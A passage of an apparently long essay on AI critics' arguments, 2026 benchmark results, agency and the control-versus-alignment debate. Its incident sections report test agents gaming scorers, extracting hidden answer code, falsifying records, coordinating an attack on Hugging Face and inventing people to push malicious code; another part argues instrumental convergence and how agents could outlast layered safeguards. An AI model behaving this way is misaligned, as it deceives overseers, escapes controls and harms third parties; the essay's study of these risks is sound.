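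For a given average error rate, clustering makes error-free answers more common. Suppose a model still makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens on average, but in runs of ten. A run then starts only about once every 10,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of containing no mistakes. The other 10% of answers will contain runs of mistakes. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) claims that clustered errors can push the error-free share below what the formula gives, but this can happen only if the average error rate also rises. The chance of an error-free answer depends only on how often a model makes a first mistake.

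Under LeCun's formula, an answer fails after one wrong token, even if the next sentence corrects it. That standard is reasonable for a bank account number, but not for a proof in which the model detects an error and tries again.

To see how much correction helps, suppose that at each step a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e and a wrong one gets back on track with probability c. After many steps, the two flows balance. If s is the chance of being on the right track at that point, then s × e = (1 − s) × c, which gives

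s = c / (c + e)

With e = 0.001, the chance of being right settles at about 91% as the reasoning gets longer if c = 0.01, and at 50% if c = 0.001. It falls to zero only when c is zero, the case LeCun's formula describes.

LeCun's slide cites Dziri and colleagues' *Faith and Fate* (2023) in support, but one of the paper's results is a version of this calculation. If the chance of recovering from a mistake is at most c, the chance of success tends to at most c / (c + e). This limits what models can do, severely if they rarely recover, but it doesn't imply exponential decay to zero.

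Later papers that derive steeper declines start by assuming that models can't recover from errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens can't undo an earlier error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives LeCun's formula for reasoning steps instead of tokens, and states that the formula requires independent errors and a final answer that is correct only if every step is.

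A different objection is that some tokens matter much more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens and give factual claims and logical operators as examples. The rest mostly follow from grammar and the surrounding words. They replace LeCun's formula with

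P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest.

Splitting the tokens in this way makes long answers more reliable only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the answer, n. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, all the errors fall on them, and the average is still one error per 1,000 tokens. Each key token then has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, and the whole answer has a 37% chance of being error-free, the same as before. If an answer of 10,000 tokens still depended on 90 key tokens with the same error rate, its chance would stay at 37% instead of dropping to 0.005%. Arbuzov and colleagues think k does grow slowly, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all three quantities together on one benchmark.

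They also discuss a simple way to recover from errors, which is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. In one experiment they cite, this raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The most common answer can be correct even if the model is right only 37% of the time, provided its wrong answers differ. The method doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because then every attempt tends to fail in the same way.

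Models probably catch their mistakes much more often in some subjects than in others. Running code can reveal an error, and proof-checking software can reject a faulty step, but a model has no comparable check for a bad legal strategy. LeCun's formula may therefore be a better guide to open-ended work than to mathematics, although neither he nor his opponents have measured the difference.

LeCun repeated at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that language models are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (2025). Goldfeder and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length", citing LeCun's 2024 slides.

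### Learning quickly and knowing a lot

Suppose two students get the same mark in a Spanish exam, but one has lived in Madrid for ten years and the other started learning Spanish last month. The exam measures their Spanish correctly, but the same mark doesn't mean they are equally good at learning languages.

Chollet thinks AI researchers often mistake skill for intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". The more skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, the more intelligent it is, especially if the tasks are very different from those it has encountered before. By this standard, a language model that passes an exam after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime may be very skilled but not very intelligent. Developers can always increase a system's skill with more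 data, but they have to do this again for each new kind of task.

He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency directly. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small worlds that resemble video games. The player has to discover the controls and the goal without instructions. The test compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people need.

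In a 2024 podcast interview, Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, because so much money went into language models instead of other approaches. At the time, language models still did badly on his puzzles.

LeCun has come close to Chollet's position. He, Goldfeder and their colleagues also want to measure intelligence by how fast a system learns new skills. But they reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They also object to calling the result "general", because they think even humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but an ordinary computer plays much better.

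### Mistaking narrow success for progress

Mitchell's argument is about AI researchers more than about neural networks. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she describes a series of mistakes that have made the field too optimistic since the 1950s. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. She quotes an old joke that compares this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

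The expert systems of the 1980s fit her account well. These programs captured a specialist's knowledge in rules that programmers had to enter by hand. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) recounts that one of them saved a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year. But the systems didn't learn, they broke down when something unforeseen happened, and they didn't lead to general intelligence.

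Mitchell also warns that the names of tests can mislead. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a program beats the average person on it, and newspapers report that computers now read better than people. ARC-AGI has the same problem, since a high score on a test with "AGI" in its name is easily mistaken for AGI. Marcus made this point about the latest ARC-AGI results.

Mitchell's history is a good reason to distrust any particular announcement, but it's a weaker guide to when AGI will arrive. If AGI does arrive, a long series of false alarms will have come before it, so past false alarms don't show how many are left. Today's language models are also less narrow than her historical examples, such as chess programs, because a single model can write code, draft a contract and attempt a proof.

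### The scores since 2025

Critics once cited low scores on hard tests as evidence that language models couldn't reason about new problems. The scores aren't low any more.

| Test | Earlier score | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (OpenAI's own table) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model at the March 2026 release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard setup) |
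| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at the July 2025 launch) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The 2025 score of 5%, given in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), is for the original 50 problems. OpenAI's 98%, reported in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), is for a corrected set of 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but no plausible correction could account for the whole rise from 5% to 98%.

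The ARC-AGI-3 result is more awkward for the critics, because Chollet built the test so that stored knowledge would help little. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) says that the 96% refers to levels completed with a setup adapted to OpenAI's model. Astra scored 99.9% overall with that setup.

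ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. The worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal. Real work usually isn't like that. Marcus responded similarly in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the system impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and suspected it would do best where a computer can check the answer. He also noted that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, got to try Astra before its release.

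Astra learned the rules of each small world in few actions, but Chollet's definition suggests that a fair measure of its efficiency would also count all its earlier training. A company can generate millions of practice puzzles, and a model trained on them starts the test with a lot of relevant experience. It is hard to judge from outside whether OpenAI did this, and Marcus complained that the company had revealed little about how the system works.

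These replies are reasonable, but they concede a lot. A few years ago, critics could point to short puzzles that most people solved and language models didn't. Now they have to appeal to open-ended work, where performance is harder to measure, so it's harder to show that AI is failing.

At the end of 2024, Marcus tried to be specific by making a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten difficult tasks. They range from following the plot of a new film to writing a prize-worthy book. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI, he thought Astra might manage one or two.

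### Are these still the systems the critics attacked?

Some of the critics also argue that the companies got these scores by quietly abandoning pure deep learning. Three changes bear on this claim: models now reason at length before they answer, run inside conventional software, and write symbols for their own use.

**Reasoning at length** addresses one of LeCun's complaints. In 2024 he objected that a language model puts no more effort into a hard problem than an easy one, because it does the same amount of computing for every token. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use more tokens on a hard problem and so do more computing. According to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of one of his talks, he regards this as a trick and wants a system that searches for the answer that best meets an explicit objective. Chollet took such models more seriously. When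 o3 did well on the first version of his test in December 2024, he called it a real breakthrough and guessed that the model was searching through possible lines of reasoning.

Critics and developers can describe the same model quite differently. It is still a language model that predicts tokens, but its developers trained it to solve problems as well as to imitate text, so an argument about the limits of imitation doesn't automatically apply to it.

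Marcus emphasizes the addition of conventional software to AI systems. In a November 2026 interview discussed by Infobae, he said that companies have wrapped their models in ordinary programs since late 2023 but don't admit it, out of pride and because investors like a simple story. That story is that scale matters most. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he had hypothesized since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training.

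The industry calls the surrounding program a harness. It passes information to the model, carries out its requests, and controls which tools and files it can use. One harness became public in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request, the harness carries it out, and the model continues. Marcus calls the combination of model and harness neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programming.

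The 98.4% figure covers only the code in the published program. It leaves out the model, whose abilities lie in the strengths of its connections, so it doesn't measure how much of the thinking the harness does. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, points out that the expertise now comes from the model, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. In the expert systems of the 1980s, the rules held the expertise.

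But the harness, the software around a model, can make a big difference. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one that preserves the model's internal state and manages what it remembers. More than a third of the adapted score therefore depended on the harness. Even the standard setup scored far above anything that existed in March, so these results don't show that language models would be useless without elaborate software.

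**Symbols that a model writes for itself** are better evidence for Marcus's view. While solving ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote compact notes on where the parts of each world were and which control moved them, and used these notes to work out its next moves. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He added that the key question is how robust the ability is.

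If a neural network learned through training to write and use these notes, Marcus was right that symbols matter. But in that case nobody had to build the symbols in by hand, so the need for them doesn't show that deep learning will stop making progress. His forecast depended on the companies either ignoring his advice or finding it hard to follow.

### What dates do the critics give?

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote at the start of the year that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought few people would still disagree in public. This prediction doesn't imply a long timeline, since someone who expects AGI in 2029 could accept it. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) reports his more lasting view that pure language models won't reach AGI without symbolic techniques. After Astra was released, he said it still fell short of the usual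 definitions of AGI.

Chollet has changed his mind the most. In 2025 he reportedly shortened his timeline for AGI from about ten years to about five, after models began to adapt to tasks they hadn't seen. That would put AGI around 2030, earlier than many people who have never criticized deep learning expect.

LeCun still holds that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence ...*, 2026). But he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, and he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He now runs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. If it succeeds quickly, human-level AI will arrive soon even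 though he was right about language models.

Mitchell's argument is a reason to add some years to any forecast that relies on recent successes, but it doesn't establish how many.

This argument depends heavily on how long the missing ideas will take to find, and history gives little assurance that it will be long. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. Marcus predicted that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would escalate in 2026, and said that a more open-minded field could make real progress. There is less reason to expect AGI to be late if the laboratories listen to critics like him.

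## Do AI systems pursue goals of their own?

An AI system could match people at most cognitive work and still do nothing until somebody gave it a question. Whether future systems will be like that affects forecasts of both timelines and risk. Systems that can't pursue a goal through weeks of unsupervised work will replace few workers, so AI will take longer to transform the economy. A takeover is also unlikely if systems have no goals of their own, because they would have no reason to seize power.

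These two doubts are easy to confuse. The first is about agency, the capacity to pursue goals over many steps without anyone directing each one. The second is about where the goals come from. A satnav finds a new route to its destination after every wrong turn, but the driver chose the destination. A toddler has plenty of goals of her own but can't pursue any of them for long.

### Intelligence without ambition

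In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", and they emphasize the role of institutions in shaping AI's effects on society. They don't deny that software can carry out a long task. In a footnote, they leave open whether an individual user should think of an AI system as a tool or as something more like an intern.

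They do doubt that agents will take over whole jobs. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan described most cognitive work as a sandwich. About a third is deciding what to do, a third is doing it, and a third is delivering the result, which includes checking, maintaining and answering for it. AI already writes most code, but people still decide what to do and deliver the result, and he said the number of employed software engineers was still growing. Mounk asked what would stop agents from learning to decide and check as well within three, five or ten years. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. Employment figures can't resolve it because they reflect only how much of the job today's agents leave to people.

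In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. AI systems therefore didn't need to evolve such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

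The psychologist Steven Pinker has made much the same argument. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that goals are not part of intelligence, and that stories of robot takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it.

Zador and LeCun support their case with elephants. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. The females show that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. But the males are an awkward example, since they seek dominance as a means to mating, and a machine might seek it as a means to some other goal.

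### Instrumental convergence

The standard reply accepts most of what Pinker, Zador and LeCun say about intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal, which is close to Pinker's own view. But he also argued that almost any final goal gives a system reason to stay in operation, become more capable and acquire resources, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. Even a system with no survival instinct therefore has reason to resist shutdown if it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

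The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in an online debate about the article. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off on the way. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is p, and disabling the switch first would lower the robot's chance of success by k, because it takes time or might go wrong. Then

P(success if it leaves the switch alone) = 1 − p

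P(success if it disables the switch) = 1 − k

The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever k is smaller than p. Nothing in the calculation involves fear or ambition.

The chance of a shutdown before the task is finished, p, depends heavily on how long the task takes. If the chance is 0.1% in any hour, then p is 0.1% for a one-hour task but about 63% for a 1,000-hour task. Disabling the switch is hardly ever worth the trouble for a short task. So the long, unsupervised jobs that would make agents most valuable to employers are also the ones where resisting shutdown would help most.

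The argument depends on several assumptions. The system has to choose its actions by their likely effect on a goal, and it isn't obvious that a language model does this consistently. It also has to have information about the switch and be able to disable it without much effort or risk. A weak system under close supervision would probably fail if it tried, and be shut down sooner. The goal also has to leave out what the system's designers care about. LeCun replied to Russell that people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine such an objective without building in safeguards.

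Even if a robot told to fetch coffee would disable its off switch to avoid failing, it would have little reason to take over the world. It needs a cup, a machine and some electricity, and having more of them wouldn't help it much. Instrumental convergence supports a fear of takeover only for systems that have goals more power would keep advancing and a realistic chance of gaining that power.

Companies have strong reasons to build systems that meet the first of these assumptions, because customers pay for agents that get things done. Country News notes that AI companies are marketing agents as the future of business. OpenAI wants to turn ChatGPT from a content generator into an assistant that acts for its users, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, and it faces pressure to make a profit. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on OpenAI's own new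 test of errands such as flat-hunting and meal planning, while GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 49.3%. People are therefore likely to give AI systems many goals, even if the systems never have any of their own.

### How long can agents work alone?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives them tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people four hours.

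Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on METR's chart, the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models can do has doubled about every four months. At that rate, four hours would grow to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in less than two years. If the trend held for ordinary work, there would soon be little reason to doubt that AI can do long tasks.

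By 2026, though, the chart had become hard to interpret. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

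METR has since turned to harder and less tidy work. Its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including one on conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

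According to Newsroom America, progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but the models did much worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the move toward more creative tests. He and Narayanan had published an essay in August arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

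Naam thinks the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their employees' use of AI. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upward to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some gap, because an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the programmers with general skills whose times METR uses. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

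A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at METR's pace. But Naam says OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than METR's pace between June and October 2026. However, employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may try harder ones as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents on long tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12%. The tasks had an eight-hour limit, and no model succeeded at any of the legal ones, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some scores in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. The results suggest that few firms could yet give an agent a day of specialist work without supervision. They don't mean that agents fail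 at 88% of ordinary office work, because SemiAnalysis made the test very hard on purpose.

### Capable but unreliable

An agent that can do a task may not do it every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see whether reliability had improved along with capability. Two of the study's three main contributors, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued publicly that unreliability slows AI down.

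The researchers tested the agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assignments for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail now and then, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

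Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how demanding the idea of reliability is. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its score for that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. The agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they were right, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which is what a supervisor needs to know.

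The formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails every time. An agent that goes from failing all five attempts at a task to succeeding in four has become much more useful, but its consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed their measures to be separate from capability, so consistency can stay flat while agents improve a lot. They also tested each set of tasks with only one software setup around the model, and used a language model to judge the safety of the agents' actions.

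Their most useful point for forecasting is that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant, because a person catches the mistakes. If it sends refunds to customers on its own, every failure reaches a customer. This helps explain why programmers adopted AI so quickly and why the same models haven't replaced many of them.

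The findings support a long timeline for AI's impact, at least while reliability improves this slowly, but they are less reassuring about the risk of catastrophe. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service test less often than older ones. However, Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### What the test agents did in 2026

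In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators read the agents' written reasoning, so words such as "believed" below describe what the agents wrote and don't imply that the agents were conscious.

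The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents given these programs began to look for ways to cheat. Within hours they had a general method of producing the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They spent days on joint projects to deceive the scorer, and their main reason for attacking Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

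The agents were organized to a degree that surprised many people. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop, but still sometimes quarreled. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing their task but would give the others useful information. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused.

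The attack faded after a large group of agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face then locked out the rest, so nobody knows what the agents would have done with more time.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and couldn't experiment on the main model involved. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. The same model had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation, and they admit that it might have misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they disclose.

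The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person by an agent that had no specific instructions to deceive.

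Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. It acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. But that rate isn't a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

AISI blames some of its own decisions for the agents' behavior. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe no permitted solution existed. But some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

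### Just chasing the score?

The less alarming reading is that developers had trained these systems to get high scores, and the systems went too far in looking for ways to get them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach accepts that the agents were cheating on a test but says this doesn't prove they had a general hostile goal. He thinks a boundary stated in a prompt needs network rules to enforce it.

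Several details fit this reading. The agents became less interested in Hugging Face when they found little there about the scorer. When they tried to falsify records of their own actions, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The impossible tasks and missing safeguards also made cheating more likely than in ordinary use. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is hard to believe of AISI, which has no models to sell and published a list of its own mistakes.

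Others think the incidents revealed abilities that the doubters had thought AI systems lacked. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the Hugging Face attack showed the highest level of autonomy seen from a language model in a cyber operation, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The careers organization 80,000 Hours says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that once-theoretical arguments about losing control are now coming true. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was normal and that the models' capability was what had changed.

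The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Instrumental convergence predicts that even a system with a modest, non-hostile goal will seek access, information and freedom from oversight if these help, and the agents did so for the sake of a test score. They didn't try to take over anything for its own sake, so the incidents provide no evidence of the drive to dominate that Zador and LeCun doubt. But the incidents weaken the next step in the argument, that AI without such a drive will stay under our command, because the agents pursued a passing mark when OpenAI wanted an honest measurement.

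Neither theory fully explains the experiments in which agents gave up their own chances. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to sacrifice it to help others, and an agent bent on self-preservation wouldn't have volunteered. Many of the agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Training may also have taught them to help other agents. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, training can produce persistent and cooperative behavior without natural selection, and Zador and LeCun's contrast between animals and machines is less reassuring than it seemed.

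The investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine this in future incidents, including the "motives" behind them. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In GDPx, models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, which points to a similar problem.

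Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people created the conditions for these incidents and could have prevented them with better safeguards outside the model. Their claim that society decides what becomes of AI still stands, but it's harder to keep thinking of an agent as a tool when it assigns work to hundreds of other agents.

The incidents also show that persistence and reliability, which the word "agency" tends to conflate, are separate abilities. The agents kept working for days, but they misunderstood the scoring, damaged their own runs and got in each other's way. That would frustrate an employer, but an attack needs far less reliability, because one agent's success can let in all the others, as it did at Hugging Face. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 99.9%. Agents' unreliability is therefore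 a good reason to expect AI to transform work slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be safe.

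## Why does the normal-technology view rate catastrophe as unlikely?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They consider catastrophe unlikely because they think people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful ones.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale of intelligence that many arguments for AI risk begin with, on which other animals rank below people and a future superintelligence ranks far above them. They say that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species along a single line, and that it's the wrong thing to measure anyway. They argue that safety depends instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

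People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that biology doesn't limit human ability, and that AI is one more tool that increases it. In their view, an AI system's real competitors are therefore people who have AI systems of their own, and AI isn't more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

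Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an exception. A player who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, because chess rewards fast calculation. But they think few real tasks are like this. When a task requires reacting faster than people can, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

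Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If it means a higher position on a scale of intelligence, they think the scale is meaningless. If it means AI so capable that people equipped with AI can't compete with it, the meaning is clear enough, but they don't expect it to happen.

The AI Futures Project answers the point about definitions with a spoof paper from 2017, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether you go by length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger by either measure. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

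The spoof is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it's less effective against the claim about power, since pilots can fly a jumbo jet many times their size.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, more capable AI systems gain more power. Then people lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to make a very powerful system act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too brittle for this and would rather keep AI systems from gaining that much power.

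Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many opportunities to control AI because harm comes from deploying it rather than developing it, and a new capability has to go through many people and organizations before it affects society. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

"AI as Normal Technology" favors controlling AI with methods that engineers already use, rather than having a person approve every decision. Requiring approval each time would cancel most of the benefit of automation, and the person would probably end up approving everything without reading it. Instead, auditors can test a system before its release, monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a preset limit. Under the principle of least privilege, which comes from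 cybersecurity, a program gets access only to what its task requires, so a program that pays invoices wouldn't be able to change passwords.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They think companies will mostly adopt it voluntarily, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

A simple calculation shows why layers of protection are attractive. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards, and each stops 90% of dangerous actions. The chance that an action gets past all four is

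0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. But a system that keeps trying has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 10,000 attempts, and one that learns from its failures may need far fewer. The safeguards also may not be independent, since an agent that steals an administrator's password might get past all four at once. Layered controls are therefore much better protection against a faulty machine than against a determined burglar.

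The AI Futures Project's main objection is that a superintelligence would be more like the burglar. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. For stronger AI, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and not-Mossad. A good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but nothing you do will protect you from Mossad. An agency that has to worry about foreign spies uses cybersecurity but also tries to make sure its own staff are loyal, which is the human equivalent of alignment.

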